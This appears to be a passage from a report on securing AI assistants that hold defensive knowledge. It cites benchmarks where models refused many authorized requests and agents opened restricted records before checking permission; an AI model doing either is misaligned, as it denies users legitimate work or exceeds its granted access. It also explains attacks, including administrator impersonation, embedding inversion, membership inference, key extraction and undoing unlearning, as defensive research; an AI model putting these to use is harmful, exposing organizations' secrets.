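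Company data is hard to publish, so Lorenzo and colleagues tested ARBITER on the game Dungeons & Dragons, in which each type of character may cast only certain spells. They indexed 603 spell descriptions and wrote 389 questions, of which ARBITER should block 261 and allow 128. With the best of four small open models, it made the right decision 85% of the time, with an F1 score of 89%.

Precision is the share of blocked questions that the system was right to block, and recall is the share of forbidden questions that it blocked. F1 is their harmonic mean, 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall), which is low if either measure is low. ARBITER's precision was 87% and its recall was 91%, so it let through about 24 of the 261 forbidden questions and refused about 35 of the 128 allowed ones.

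Both kinds of error would be serious for incident plans. Suppose an intruder with an ordinary employee's account asks about the sealed ransomware plan, and each question has an independent 9% chance of being answered. The chance of at least one answer is about 61% after 10 questions and about 90% after 25. The assistant would also refuse more than a quarter of legitimate questions, some of them perhaps in the first hour of an attack. Lorenzo and colleagues warn that the error rate may be too high for classified documents.

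A plain filter that matched roles to labels did better than ARBITER on the same questions, with 91% accuracy and an F1 score of 93%. It let through only about five forbidden questions, and those leaks occurred when the model answered from what it already knew about the game, which is widely covered online. A model that has never seen a company's incident plan can't leak it that way, so these results understate how well such filters work on private documents. Some of ARBITER's 24 leaks may also have come from what the model already knew.

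ARBITER's models were small, but recent models also made authorization errors. *SudoBench* (2026) tested ten of them on pairs of requests that differed only in whether the person had authorization. When the models had full information about who was asking and what that person could do, they refused about 92% of the unauthorized requests but completed only 54% of the authorized ones. Sometimes they refused because the material looked sensitive. Grok 4.20 was more permissive, completing 79% of authorized requests and refusing only 32% of unauthorized ones.

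Agents may also open records before confirming that they are allowed to. *DEPUTYBENCH* (2026) found that agents in simulated companies often did this. A checklist removed nearly all of these early reads and raised success on 24 tasks by 7 to 33 percentage points, depending on the model. The agents could apply the rule when reminded, but once an agent opens a restricted record, the text is already in its input.

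*Privacy Conductor* (2026) recommends placing a fixed gate between the assistant and its documents to apply a policy written by an accountable person. The gate never reads the user's request, so the wording of a request cannot change what it allows. When Arceo and Narsing tried 90 questions containing tricks such as impersonating an administrator, between 62% and 80% returned forbidden passages without permission checks, and none did with them. *Authorization Before Retrieval* (2026) suggests using AI models to help draft and review the access rules, so that a person can correct mistakes before the rules take effect.

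### Steering the model by permission

Sometimes the model has to read material that the user isn't allowed to see. For example, one page of the ransomware plan might contain both steps for all IT staff and the directors' private phone numbers. In *PERMIT*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tried to control what a model writes after it has read mixed content like this.

Each layer of a language model turns every word or part of a word into a long list of numbers, called a hidden state. Sun and colleagues gave models the same question and documents with and without a description of the user's permissions, and compared the hidden states. The description changed them in a regular way. In Qwen2.5 7B, whose hidden states have 3,584 numbers, 13 directions accounted for 80% of the change.

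Permit uses this pattern to push the model toward answers that suit the user's permission. It projects the hidden state *h* onto a small set of directions with a matrix *R*, applies an adjustment *ψ* that it has learned for that permission, and adds the difference back:

$$h' = h + \alpha R^{\mathsf{T}}\left(\psi(Rh) - Rh\right)$$

The number α sets the strength of the push. The model leaks restricted facts if the push is too weak and also withholds permitted ones if it is too strong. The best value of α was about 0.5. The original model doesn't change, and the adjustments add less than 0.002% to its size.

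Sun and colleagues tested Permit on medical records, with four job roles and four permission levels for each role. Permit's F1 in the table measures how accurately the answers included the facts the user was allowed to see, so it isn't comparable with ARBITER's score.

| Method | Llama 3.1 8B: answers that leaked | Llama 3.1 8B: F1 | Qwen2.5 7B: answers that leaked | Qwen2.5 7B: F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
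| No control | 96.8% | 85.3% | 97.0% | 77.3% |
| Rules in the prompt | 9.0% | 83.2% | 42.2% | 53.8% |
| ControlNet, an earlier steering method | 1.0% | 61.6% | 17.7% | 61.7% |
| Permit | 0.0% | 82.8% | 2.5% | 80.4% |

When users pretended to be administrators, Permit leaked in 1.0% of cases on the Llama model, compared with 14.0% when the rules were written in the prompt. These are good results for such a light method, but Sun and colleagues offer no formal guarantee and describe Permit as a supplement to access control. A determined attacker could look for questions outside the training examples. Permit also needs thousands of examples for each permission level and direct access to the model's hidden states, so a company that rents its assistant from a vendor couldn't add it. For the ransomware plan, moving the phone numbers to a separate document would be easier and safer.

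### Recovering text from embeddings

Storing or sharing embeddings without the text can still expose what the text says. An embedding looks like meaningless numbers, but it represents what a passage means, and a program can learn to turn it back into words. This is called embedding inversion. The best-known tool, Vec2Text, guesses a text, computes the guess's embedding, compares it with the stolen one, and corrects the guess. *Towards Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Mu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) counts inversion among the most severe threats to retrieval systems.

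Embedding inversion, which reconstructs text from its embeddings, can work very well. Liu and colleagues cite an experiment in which Vec2Text's reconstructions scored 83 out of 100 on BLEU, a measure of how many short runs of words two texts share. Encrypting the embeddings in a way that still allowed searching cut the score to 12. Inversion is also fast. *Ghost Vectors* (2026) found that one round of guessing took 30.7 milliseconds per record and gave 98.4% of the quality of many rounds. At that speed, a thief could process a million passages in under nine hours.

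Results depend heavily on the text, though. In the *Ghost Vectors* tests, the same ready-made tool handled the medical language in clinical notes poorly. It scored 0.009 on ROUGE-L, which runs from 0 to 1 and measures how much of a text's word sequence a reconstruction preserves. The tool would probably do badly on security notes too, because they are full of machine names and ticket numbers. But a thief who knew which embedding model the company used could train a better tool on similar documents.

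Deleting an embedding may not remove it, because many databases only mark it as deleted and stop returning it, leaving it in the index until someone rebuilds the index. *Ghost Vectors* shows that such embeddings remain recoverable, and that searches do exactly as much work after a deletion as before. A team that removes a page because it contained a secret should also rebuild the index, or encrypt the embeddings with a key the team can destroy.

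Some designers build permissions into the embeddings, for example by rotating each group's embeddings differently so that one group's questions don't match another's documents. *Isolation Is Not Confidentiality* (2026) examines how secure such schemes are. Rotation preserves the distances between a group's passages, which search depends on, so someone who steals the index can see which passages resemble one another without undoing the rotation. If the index also holds the readable text, as Security Copilot's does, the thief can read it without inverting the embeddings.

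### Testing whether a document is in the index

An intruder may learn enough just by finding out that a document exists. If the security team has a report on the intruder's own server, for example, the intruder can tell that the team has noticed the server. Researchers call testing for a document's presence membership inference. *A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) explains that an attacker can ask questions that only the document would answer, compare the assistant's replies with a copy of the suspected text, or use specially worded prompts.

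These tests are better than guessing but far from certain. In one system that Liu and colleagues cite, a test was right 70.22% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Adding random noise to the index cut the test's accuracy to 53.60% and made the system's ordinary answers 2.6% less accurate. Another method, meant for checking whether a system uses someone's personal data without permission, still had a 79.6% chance of ranking a document in the index above one outside it after someone had reworded the text to hide it.

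A test with 70% accuracy is less useful to an intruder when most of their guesses are wrong. Suppose the intruder guesses at 100 documents the team might have written, 10 of which exist, and the test is equally accurate for documents that are present and absent. It will flag seven real documents and 27 that don't exist, so only about one flagged document in five is real. Asking several questions about each guess would improve the odds but leave more prompts in the assistant's logs.

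Filtering before the search defeats most of these tests, because a document that never enters the search can't affect the answer. The tests can still work when a hidden document influences the answer, as it does when the program filters after the search, reuses an answer stored for another person, or removes forbidden wording only at the end. The assistant should also respond to a question about a forbidden document as it would to one about a document that doesn't exist, even though honest analysts then won't know there is something to request access to.

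## Can a model memorize secrets and repeat them?

Permission checks protect a document only while the assistant has to fetch it. If an organization trains a model on the document, some of the text may end up in the model's weights, which have no access control list and are the same for every user.

A model's weights don't change when it reads text during a session. If the assistant lists exposed servers for an analyst today, it can't repeat the list in a colleague's session tomorrow unless it saved the list somewhere and fetches it again. Weights change only in training, when a program shows the model a passage, measures how badly the model predicted each next word, and adjusts the weights to improve the prediction. This mostly teaches general patterns, but sometimes the model memorizes the exact words.

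A vendor may train its models on an organization's text, depending on the contract. In business contracts, vendors often promise not to train on customers' data, as Microsoft does for the OpenAI models behind Security Copilot. The terms for free consumer chatbots tend to be looser, and the employer's contract probably doesn't cover an alert that an analyst pastes into a personal chatbot account.

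A promise about training also doesn't limit what a vendor collects. *Practical Secrets Extraction Against Black-Box LLMs* (Zhao, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) cites a user's complaint that the coding tool ZCode uploaded complete project histories, which can contain passwords the developer has since deleted. The complaint was about uploading, not training, but a vendor could later train a model on the uploaded copy.

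The organization can also fine-tune a model itself, which means training a finished model further on a smaller set of examples. A security team might do this to teach the model the team's abbreviations or its way of ranking alerts. Bhatt, Rajore and colleagues (2025), in *Enterprise AI Must Enforce Participant-Aware Access Control*, warn that a model fine-tuned on confidential documents can leak them to users who have no right to see them.

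### Exposure

Researchers measure memorization by planting a secret in the training text and testing what the trained model has learned about it. Carlini, Liu and colleagues (2018) introduced a widely used score for this, called exposure, in *The Secret Sharer*. They trained a model on text that included a sentence with a random nine-digit number. They then used the model to calculate the probability of the same sentence with each possible nine-digit number, and ranked the numbers from most to least probable. Exposure is calculated from the planted number's rank.

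$$\text{exposure} = \log_2 |R| - \log_2(\text{rank})$$

Here |R| is the number of possible secrets, which is one billion for nine digits, and log₂ of a billion is about 29.9. If the planted number ranks first, its exposure is 29.9 bits, the highest possible. If it ranks thousandth, its exposure is 29.9 − 10.0 = 19.9 bits. A model that has learned nothing about the number will typically rank it around the middle of the list, which gives an exposure of about 1 bit.

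Exposure measures how much guessing the model saves a thief. Without the model, a thief would need about 500 million guesses on average to find a nine-digit number. If the model ranks the number thousandth, a thief who tries the most probable numbers first finds it on guess 1,000. Each extra bit of exposure halves the number of guesses, but the same exposure is much less dangerous for a longer secret. An exposure of 30 bits is enough to give away any nine-digit code, but a random key of 32 letters and digits has about 190 bits. The thief would still have about 160 bits to guess, which no computer could do.

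In the nine-digit experiment, the planted number ranked first, with about 15 times the probability of the runner-up, which differed by one digit. But a user who typed the start of the sentence and accepted the most probable next digit would have got a 0, while the planted number began with a 2. A top rank therefore doesn't guarantee that the model will produce the secret when someone asks.

The early results are now mainly of historical interest, but they show how much memorization depends on the training setup. Carlini and colleagues trained a model with about 600,000 weights on five megabytes of financial news, plus one sentence containing a social security number. Given the first two to four digits, the model completed the rest. They also planted phrases among a billion other sequences in the training data for Smart Compose, Google's tool for finishing sentences in emails. The model showed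 no measurable memorization of a phrase that appeared once, and a phrase that appeared 10,000 times reached an exposure of only about 10 bits. A company that fine-tunes a model on a few thousand internal documents is closer to the small experiment than to Smart Compose.

### API keys from models that return only text

An attacker needs the model's probabilities to rank candidate secrets directly, but commercial services usually hide them. Zhao and colleagues designed an attack that uses only the text a model returns. They fine-tuned three open models, each with 7 to 8 billion weights, on code containing 100 API keys from each of five services, then attacked the models as an outside customer would.

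Their attack starts from the sample code that a service publishes to show developers how to call it, with a gap where the key belongs. The researchers varied this code by adding comments, changing the spacing or renaming variables, and asked the model to fill the gap. They discarded any answer that broke the service's format, such as a Google key with the wrong opening characters, and trained a second model on the rest to imitate the first. The second model runs on the attacker's own computer, so the attacker can see its probabilities and query it without limit. Finally, the researchers generated many candidate keys with the second model and discarded those with repetitive stretches, which real random keys rarely have.

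| Model attacked | Keys recovered per 100 by asking directly | Keys recovered per 100 with the better imitation model |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Coder 7B | 28.0 | 35.0 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | 30.0 | 35.0 |
| Llama 3 8B | 44.2 | 49.4 |

Most of the recovered keys came from direct questions, which anyone can ask. Direct questions recovered 59 of 100 Google keys from the Llama model but only 14 OpenAI keys. Most of the candidate keys were false. When the prompts stayed close to the original code, about 24% of the candidate Google keys were real, compared with 2.4% of the OpenAI ones. A thief can separate real keys from false ones by trying them, though a burst of failed attempts might alert the service that issued the keys.

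These percentages don't measure a company's own risk. The researchers trained the models on small datasets of code containing keys, so the models had little else to learn. Their attack also worked best when the prompt closely resembled the training text. An outsider could model prompts on the published sample code, and an intruder who had seen a company's wiki templates could write prompts that look like its internal pages.

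Zhao and colleagues also tried one code prompt on three systems already in use, Qwen3-27B, GPT-Codex 5.3 and Claude Haiku 4.5. Each returned between one and three keys for outside services, and a GitHub search found a public copy of every one. For ethical reasons, the researchers didn't test whether the keys still worked. Because the keys were already public, this is weak evidence of danger to private documents. But training treats private and public files alike, and a company that fine-tunes a model on its own code would be training it on keys that no search engine can find.

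### Copying an answer or storing it

A fine-tuning example usually pairs an input with the answer the model should give. The model reads the input first, but training corrects only its answer. *Unmasking the Secret Code* (Schwarzschild, Thakkar and colleagues, 2026) found that the contents of the input largely determine whether the model memorizes a secret in the answer.

In one experiment, these OpenAI researchers fine-tuned the company's open model GPT-OSS-20B on 10,003 examples to sort bank customers' messages by subject. They added an invented customer name and a four-digit reference code to some examples, and the answer had to include the code. In one version of the training set, the code was visible in the customer's message, so the model could copy it. In the other, the code was hidden, so the model could answer correctly only by learning which code belonged to which message. The researchers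 then tested both models with the code hidden.

A four-digit code has 10,000 possible values, so the highest possible exposure is 13.29 bits. The model that could copy the codes had a median exposure below 1.2 bits even after each code had appeared 64 times, while the model that had to store them reached the maximum by 16 appearances. When the researchers put a different code in the message, the copying model repeated the new code every time, which confirms that it had learned to copy rather than memorize the codes.

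A security team that fine-tunes a model on old tickets could use this result. If a ticket names a server and the analyst's answer repeats the name, the model can copy it from the ticket and has little need to memorize it. If a ticket asks how to reach the backup server and the analyst gives the address from memory, the model has to learn the address. The team could add the wiki page with the address to the input so that the model can copy it there too.

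Copying protects a secret less when the model has to change the secret's form in its answer. In a similar experiment with screenshots, the researchers reversed the code's characters and shifted each a few places along the alphabet, so that the model had to decode the code before writing it out. After four appearances, exposure reached 8.76 bits out of a possible 14.29, whereas straight copying left almost none.

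Memorization also depends on when in training the model sees a secret. The researchers showed the model each code eight times, in the first, middle or last fifth of training. When every adjustment to the weights was about the same size, median exposure was 3.68 bits for early codes, 8.74 for middle ones and 13.29 for late ones. When the adjustments shrank as training went on, as is common practice, the order reversed and median exposure for late codes was only 1.32 bits.

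A code's exposure also depended on the other secrets in the training set. Codes that appeared four times had a median exposure of 3.36 bits when every planted code appeared four times, but reached the maximum when some other codes appeared more often. A company that plants one test code and finds no trace of it could therefore be badly wrong to conclude that its documents are safe.

Schwarzschild and colleagues warn that their results with planted codes don't measure the risk to real private records. Their experiments allow comparisons, such as between hidden and visible codes, but don't estimate how often a company's secrets would leak. Results for neat four-digit codes may also not apply to facts about a network. A cleverer prompt might also recover codes that theirs did not.

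### Long passages from open models

A thief who copies a model's weights can look for training text without knowing what that text contains. Ko, Billa and colleagues (2025), in *Retracing the Past*, noticed that when a model drifts off a task and starts to recite training text, it first becomes highly uncertain about the next word for a stretch. They built nonsense strings to keep a model in that state and fed them to several open models. They collected 500 answers from each model and counted those that reproduced at least 50 tokens (words or parts of words) in a row from public text collections.

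| Model | Random nonsense | Nonsense designed to cause uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B | 10.8% | 22.2% |
| Llama 1 65B | 7.4% | 16.0% |
| OLMo 7B | 1.2% | 6.0% |

These models only continue text, and models trained further to answer questions politely were harder to attack. Ko and colleagues first had to undo some of that training by fine-tuning them on questions paired with irrelevant answers, and even then only 2.8% to 6.0% of the outputs contained an exact passage. When they allowed up to ten wrong tokens in a 50-token passage, the rate rose to 18.8% for Llama 3 70B.

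The percentages are shares of the models' answers, so they don't mean that a thief could recover 22% of the training text. The attacker also can't choose which text a model repeats. In one example, the model repeated the psalm that begins "The Lord is my shepherd," which must have appeared in the training text many times. Ko and colleagues found that the models often reproduced highly structured material, including factual summaries, software descriptions and formal institutional prose. Response plans and server inventories have a similar structure, though the study didn't test a model trained on such documents.

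### What raises and lowers the risk

Earlier research consistently found that models memorize more when they are larger and when a passage appears more often in the training data, according to the review in Luo, Yu and colleagues (2026), *Characterizing Memorization in Diffusion Language Models*. Luo, Yu and colleagues also found that models that fill in blanks in varying order leak much less personal data than models that write from left to right. Most assistants still use left-to-right models.

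The same study uses a formula for how many times an attacker has to ask. If one answer contains the secret with probability q, an attacker who wants to succeed with probability p needs at least n attempts:

$$n \ge \frac{\log(1-p)}{\log(1-q)}$$

If q is 1%, it takes about 230 attempts to have a 90% chance of success. If q is 0.1%, it takes about 2,300. For a secret of several tokens, q is the product of the chances of getting each token right, so it falls quickly when the model is unsure. If a key has 20 tokens and the model gives each correct one a 90% probability, about one answer in eight will contain the whole key. At 50% per token, only about one in a million will. Repeating a key in the training data can raise the model's per-token probability from 50% to 90%.

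Removing duplicates before training therefore helps, but ordinary methods look for repeated documents or long passages, so they would miss a password repeated across nine different wiki pages. The scanner that removes secrets before indexing is just as useful before training, but it has to find all nine copies.

How developers train a model also affects how much it memorizes. *VaultGemma* (2025), Google's report on the model of the same name, finds detectable memorization in all the ordinary Gemma models it compares, though less in each newer generation. Changes in design and training lowered the rate without providing a formal privacy guarantee.

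### Differential privacy

Carlini and colleagues found that usual remedies, such as stopping training early, did not prevent memorization. Only differential privacy, which limits how much any one passage can affect the finished model, removed it entirely, though the model performed somewhat worse.

Suppose D is a set of training passages and D′ is the same set with one passage removed. M is a training procedure that includes some randomness, so each run can produce a different model, and S is any group of models it might produce. The procedure is (ε, δ)-differentially private if this holds for every choice of D, D′ and S, and also with D and D′ swapped:

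$$\Pr[M(D) \in S] \le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M(D') \in S] + \delta$$

Under differential privacy, when ε and δ are small, training with a given passage produces almost the same distribution of possible models as training without it, so the model can't reveal much about that passage. Developers achieve this by limiting how much each passage can change the weights at each training step and adding random noise to the combined change.

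Google trained VaultGemma, a model with a billion weights, using ε = 2 and a δ of about one in nine billion. Since e² is about 7.4, an attack on the model can succeed at most about 7.4 times as often as it would if a given passage had not been in the training data. If a random nine-digit code appears in only one passage, the chance of guessing it in one try rises from one in a billion to at most 7.5 in a billion. When the team gave VaultGemma the first 50 tokens of each of about a million training samples, it never continued with the next 50, even approximately.

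The guarantee covers one stretch of 1,024 tokens, and each repeat counts as a separate stretch. If a password appears in nine stretches, the limit on how much training can raise the chance of the model repeating it grows from a factor of e² (about 7) to e¹⁸ (about 66 million), which gives a nine-digit code little protection. Differential privacy therefore still depends on someone finding the copies before training.

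It also makes the model much less accurate. VaultGemma answered 11.2% of the questions in TriviaQA, a test of general knowledge, compared with 39.8% for Gemma 3 1B, an ordinary model of the same size, and 6.0% for GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019. The Google team says VaultGemma is about as useful as ordinary models from five years earlier. Part of the gap with Gemma 3 probably comes from that model's newer training methods.

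The loss is worse for defensive knowledge than these scores suggest, because the useful facts are often rare. The wiki page that explains why two payroll servers will go without a patch may be the only written record of the reason. Differential privacy keeps the model from learning much from any single passage, so it would hide the payroll exception from the analyst as well as from the thief. The model could still learn how the team usually writes up an alert, because the format recurs across thousands of tickets.

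Hiding individual passages with noise is also harder for small organizations. VaultGemma's training used about 518,000 passages for each weight update, so the noise that hid one passage was small compared with their combined effect. A security team with 5,000 documents would need much more noise, relative to the amount of text, for the same guarantee.

### A separate part of the model for each compartment

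An organization could also keep each compartment's knowledge in its own part of the model. *Permissioned LLMs* (Jayaraman, Marathe and colleagues, 2025) leaves a finished model's weights unchanged and trains an adapter for each compartment, a small set of extra weights that works alongside the main ones. When a user signs in, the system switches on only the adapters for that user's compartments. The model computes its answer without the others, so no wording of a question can draw out what they contain.

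The adapters protect secrets better than asking the model to keep them. Jayaraman and colleagues also tried writing the access rules into the prompt and found that this didn't work. However, the adapters' protection depends on the sign-in system, since anyone who can pose as a member of the response team gets that team's adapter. An intruder who controls the server can copy all of the adapters.

The researchers tested the method on Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B with five collections of text, each divided into 3 to 10 compartments. Accuracy on short factual questions fell by up to about 50 percentage points when they switched on the wrong compartment's adapter, so the knowledge had stayed largely in the adapter for its own compartment. An auditor could also identify the active adapter almost perfectly.

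Users who belong to several compartments are harder to serve. Two adapters switched on at once interfered with each other, and with more than two the model's performance collapsed. Merging the adapters into one worked better for three or more compartments, but performance still fell as the number grew. Training a new adapter for each combination of compartments that someone needs worked best. The number of possible combinations grows very quickly, as it does with separate indexes for groups of readers. Jayaraman and colleagues expect a real organization to need only a small share of them, but acknowledge that the approach doesn't scale well beyond a handful of compartments.

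Separate adapters, like separate encryption keys and separate assistants, work worst for questions that need data from more than one compartment. They would suit a company that runs security for several customers and never needs to combine their data.

### Does unlearning remove a secret?

If a model has already memorized something, its owner can try to remove it with further training, which is called unlearning. A common method reverses the usual training on the unwanted text, so that each adjustment makes the text less probable. The owner also trains the model on other text to preserve its general ability.

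Unlearning that looks complete can be undone when a company compresses the model. Companies often do this before they use a model by rounding its weights to fewer possible values, which is called quantization. *QUAIL* (2026) explains that unlearning changes most weights only slightly, to avoid damaging the model, so rounding can erase the changes. Suppose unlearning moves a weight from 0.52 to 0.53, and the company then rounds every weight to the nearest tenth. Both values become 0.5, and the result is nearly identical to a rounded model that never went through unlearning. The effect is strongest with 4-bit rounding, which allows only 16 values.

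*Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction* (2026) calls rounding a model's weights one of the easiest attacks on unlearning, since the attacker needs no special prompts or further training. A thief with a copy of the weights could round them to recover a secret, and a company could bring the secret back by accident if it tested the full model, found the secret gone, and then installed the compressed version.

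*Quantization-Robust LLM Unlearning via Low-Rank Adaptation* (2026) found that training a model away from a text, with nothing to preserve its other abilities, left almost no trace of the text even after 4-bit rounding, but the model also lost its other abilities. Newer methods work better. *KUDA* (2026) reports that 4-bit and 8-bit rounding did not consistently recover the removed knowledge. The method in *Quantization-Robust Unlearning through the Lens of Retain-Forget Loss Landscapes Interaction* (2026) also resists rounding, and needs to alter only about 0.1% of the weights on its two tests.

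Secrets can also come back without rounding. *A Survey on Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2025) describes models that unlearned something in one language but retained it in another. Current methods also work poorly on linked facts, because removing one fact in a chain often leaves the rest. For example, a team might remove the sentence about two unpatched payroll servers, but the model might still link payroll to the old program and the old program to the missing patch.

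A memorized password doesn't require unlearning, because changing the password is quicker and sure to work. Unlearning would be useful for a network design, but every trace would have to be gone, and current tests can't show that. Retraining without the document is still the dependable remedy. An organization that uses adapters can discard the affected one and train a new one without the document, which takes far less computing power than retraining the whole model.

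### Keeping knowledge in an index or in weights

| | Index | Weights of one shared model | An adapter for each compartment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removing a document | Delete its passages and rebuild the index | Retrain from an earlier version of the model | Retrain every adapter that learned from it |
| Limiting each user | Check permission for every passage | No reliable way | Switch on only the user's adapters |
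| Investigating a theft by questions | Logs can list the passages the assistant fetched | Logs can hold questions and answers but no sources | Logs can also show which adapters were on |

Secrets are harder to recover from a stolen model's weights than from a stolen index. A thief can usually read every page of a copied index in full, but gets only fragments from a model, many of them unreliable. The model could, for example, mix real server names with invented ones. The thief may need weeks to learn what the index would reveal in an afternoon.

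Cloudflare had a record of the tickets its intruder opened, but a victim of weight theft has no such record of what the thief extracts from the model. The team therefore has to assume that the thief can recover anything in the training documents. Extraction through questions is also hard to spot. The attack by Zhao and colleagues first sends ordinary-looking requests to complete some code, then does the long search on the attacker's own machine, where the victim can't see it.

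A security team can plant a false login in its documents, one that no employee has reason to use, and set an alarm on it. If someone tries the login, the team learns that a document has leaked. A false login in a model's training text could also reveal a leak, but only if the model memorized it and the thief extracted it, so the lack of an alarm would be weak evidence that nothing had leaked.

All this favors fine-tuning for skills and the index for facts. A team can train a model to write search queries or summarize alerts in its house style, with the relevant documents in the input so that the model learns to copy from them. The team can scan the training examples for secrets first, and use a credential broker so that the model never handles a working password. The facts then stay in documents that someone can correct, restrict or delete.

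If a model repeats a password, the team can change the password. If the model has memorized a network design, the team can withdraw its own model, but anyone with a stolen copy can still use it to learn the design until the organization rebuilds the network.

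## Is one guarded assistant safer than many scattered stores?

An organization that keeps defensive knowledge out of an assistant still has that knowledge in its wikis, tickets and inboxes. In 2023, an intruder at Cloudflare found a good deal of such knowledge by searching the company's wiki. The useful comparison is therefore between an assistant and those stores as they are currently protected.

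One store is easier to look after than ten. The team can patch one program, watch one set of logs and review one list of readers, and no store goes unpatched because its owner has left. *Homogeneous Enclave Software Vs Controlled Heterogeneous Enclave Software* (Schneider, 2008), a report on an expert workshop for the US Air Force, makes a similar argument about desktop computers. The participants believed that most break-ins exploited setup mistakes. If experts build one setup carefully and everyone uses it, it will contain fewer mistakes than thousands of local ones. The workshop had no data on how common such break-ins were.

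Universities provide some evidence. *Centralized IT Decision Making and Cybersecurity Breaches* (Liu, Huang and Lucas, 2020) followed 504 US institutions over four years and found fewer breaches where a central office made the IT decisions, especially at institutions running a wide mix of systems. *How To Guard Against Cyber Attacks* (2020), a summary from Maryland Smith, the business school of two of the researchers, suggests that a central office can afford specialists that a single department can't, and can warn everyone once it finds a weakness. But the study measured who made the decisions, not where the data was stored, so a company could get the same benefits by having one team set the rules for ten separate stores.

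If a team indexes its wiki for an assistant and leaves the wiki open, an intruder has one more place to look. Centralizing reduces the number of targets only if someone then closes or locks down the originals, which is hard to do with tickets and chat because people use them all day.

### How much faster do defenders work?

The best argument for accepting the extra risk is that an assistant can speed up incident response, since an intruder keeps doing damage until someone stops them. Most of the evidence comes from Microsoft. *Generative AI and Security Operations Center Productivity* (Bono, Grana and Xu, 2024), written by Microsoft employees, compares 89 organizations that had adopted Security Copilot with 88 similar ones that had not, using 95,522 incidents from March to August 2024. It compares the change in resolution times after each adopter started using the assistant with the change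 over the same period at the matched organizations. By the third month, adopters were resolving incidents about 30% faster than expected from that comparison.

That figure is uncertain. The estimates for the first two months were a 3% increase in time and a 13% decrease, and either could have been chance. The third month's result was barely statistically significant (p = 0.0487), and it fell to 23% and lost significance when the researchers included very short incidents. They counted only incidents that staff resolved within 12 hours, which left out any break-in that took weeks to clear up. The organizations also chose whether to adopt Copilot, and as Bono and colleagues acknowledge, a company that bought it might have had a larger security budget that year and hired more analysts.

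Microsoft has since run a randomized experiment on a narrower task, sorting emails that its employees had reported as suspicious. In *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent* (Bono, 2025), some of the 167 outside analysts worked alone, while others saw an AI agent's verdicts and reasons, with the emails it suspected at the top of the list. Analysts with the agent found up to 6.5 times as many malicious emails per minute, or 3.1 times under more pessimistic assumptions about the agent's accuracy and the share of malicious emails.

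Analysts working with the agent spent 50.5 seconds on each email, against 56.9 for those working alone, a difference that could be chance. The 6.5 figure assumes that analysts skip every email the agent has cleared, which is how the product works, and about 83% of the gain came from skipping those emails. Microsoft's sales brochure *Security Copilot* describes the same result as finding malicious emails "550% faster."

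Skipping emails is safe only if the agent is right. Bono added some false verdicts to see how analysts would respond. When the agent wrongly cleared a malicious email, analysts who saw its verdict missed the email 46% of the time, compared with 17% for those working alone. An attacker who got an email cleared with planted text would benefit from the same trust, and in the real product no analyst would see the email at all.

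*It is Not Yet Another Tool* (Banstola, Irving and colleagues, 2026) provides the most useful recent evidence from outside Microsoft. Two doctoral students worked as analysts in a university's security operations center and built an assistant around the job. Six experienced colleagues then used it on 108 tickets over about three months. The assistant fetched logs, threat reports and the records that link a device to its owner, and drafted a report. It could read from these systems but not change them, and it ran on a computer inside the center, so no sensitive data left the university.

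The three heaviest users saved an estimated 30% to 50% of their time. The researchers had to compare recorded times with the analysts' own guesses about how long the work used to take, and the analysts chose which tickets to give the assistant. One analyst typically closed tickets in 7.6 minutes, compared with a guess of about 15 without help. Another took 20.6 minutes, well above the 8 the analyst had guessed for a routine ticket.

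Banstola and colleagues won't publish the assistant's code or its standing instructions. These show which records the team checks for each type of alert and when it stops looking, which amounts to "a map of the organization's potential security blind spots." An assistant that closely follows a team's methods therefore holds defensive knowledge even if nobody has given it any documents.

These gains may not depend much on concentration. Sorting reported emails takes little knowledge of the network, and the university's assistant used a fixed set of read-only lookups. None of these studies tested this by comparing an assistant that can read everything with one that can read only what a single type of alert requires. They also measured how much time staff spent, but not whether intruders did less harm.

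### Richer targets and common flaws

A store that holds everything is worth more effort to an attacker, and a product that many organizations use is worth more still. Geer, Pfleeger and colleagues (2003), in *CyberInsecurity*, applied the second point to Microsoft, whose software ran on most of the world's computers. They compared its dominance to a monoculture, a field planted with a single crop that one disease can destroy. Freedom to Tinker (2004), a technology policy blog, explains that attackers are more likely to choose a common product, and that an infection spreads faster because most of the machines it tries to reach have the same flaw.

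In *Monoculture*, a printed exchange (Geer and Aucsmith, 2003), Geer separates the danger of monoculture from attacks on things that exist only once, such as an airport's approach radar. He treats the unique asset as the easier problem because its owner can pay for layers of defense and a spare. A defensive assistant can present both problems, since it is a unique asset to the company that relies on it and a monoculture if its vendor serves thousands of companies. A spare also helps less with an assistant than with a radar, because it protects against loss but gives a thief a second place to steal the secret index.

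Defenders of standard software had good replies. Aucsmith pointed out that airlines don't buy as many types of aircraft as possible to guard against a design fault in one, because a mixed fleet costs too much to run. According to eWeek's *Security Experts Debate Danger of Computing Monoculture*, Microsoft's Scott Charney argued that having two operating systems would hardly help if a small share of machines could do broad damage, and that real protection would require millions of them.

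Schneier, who had helped write the 2003 paper, came to agree with much of this in *The Dangers of a Software Monoculture* (2010). Computers with the same operating system still differ in their settings and surrounding defenses, which is partly why the Storm worm reached at most 10 million of more than a billion possible victims. He also thought experts could secure one system better than less expert staff could secure two, and that a mixed network is only as secure as its weakest part.

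The safety of scattered stores depends on what an intruder can do after breaking into one of them. Ten stores are worse than one if breaking into the weakest gives access to the other nine. If it gives access only to its own contents, the intruder gets a tenth of the knowledge and has to start again. Many companies think their stores are separate in this way, but one sign-in opens the wiki, the tickets and the shared drive.

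Records from US federal agencies give mixed evidence. Pang and Tanriverdi (2017), in *Security Breaches in the U.S. Federal Government*, used incident reports from 2012 to 2015 and found that agencies concentrated in one place had more incidents than agencies spread across the country. They suspect that intruders think concentrated information is more worth their time. But an agency with many offices may still keep its data in one building, and a count of incidents doesn't measure how severe each one was. Agencies that moved old systems to the cloud had fewer incidents, although this concentrates more data with a few large vendors.

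The dispersal finding deserves less weight than the others. The highlights of the journal version, *Strategic roles of IT modernization and cloud migration in reducing cybersecurity risks* (2022), cover modernization and the cloud but not dispersal. Pang and Tanriverdi also cite earlier research in which connecting systems reduced the number of weak points but increased the damage a breach could do.

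### Cells and hubs

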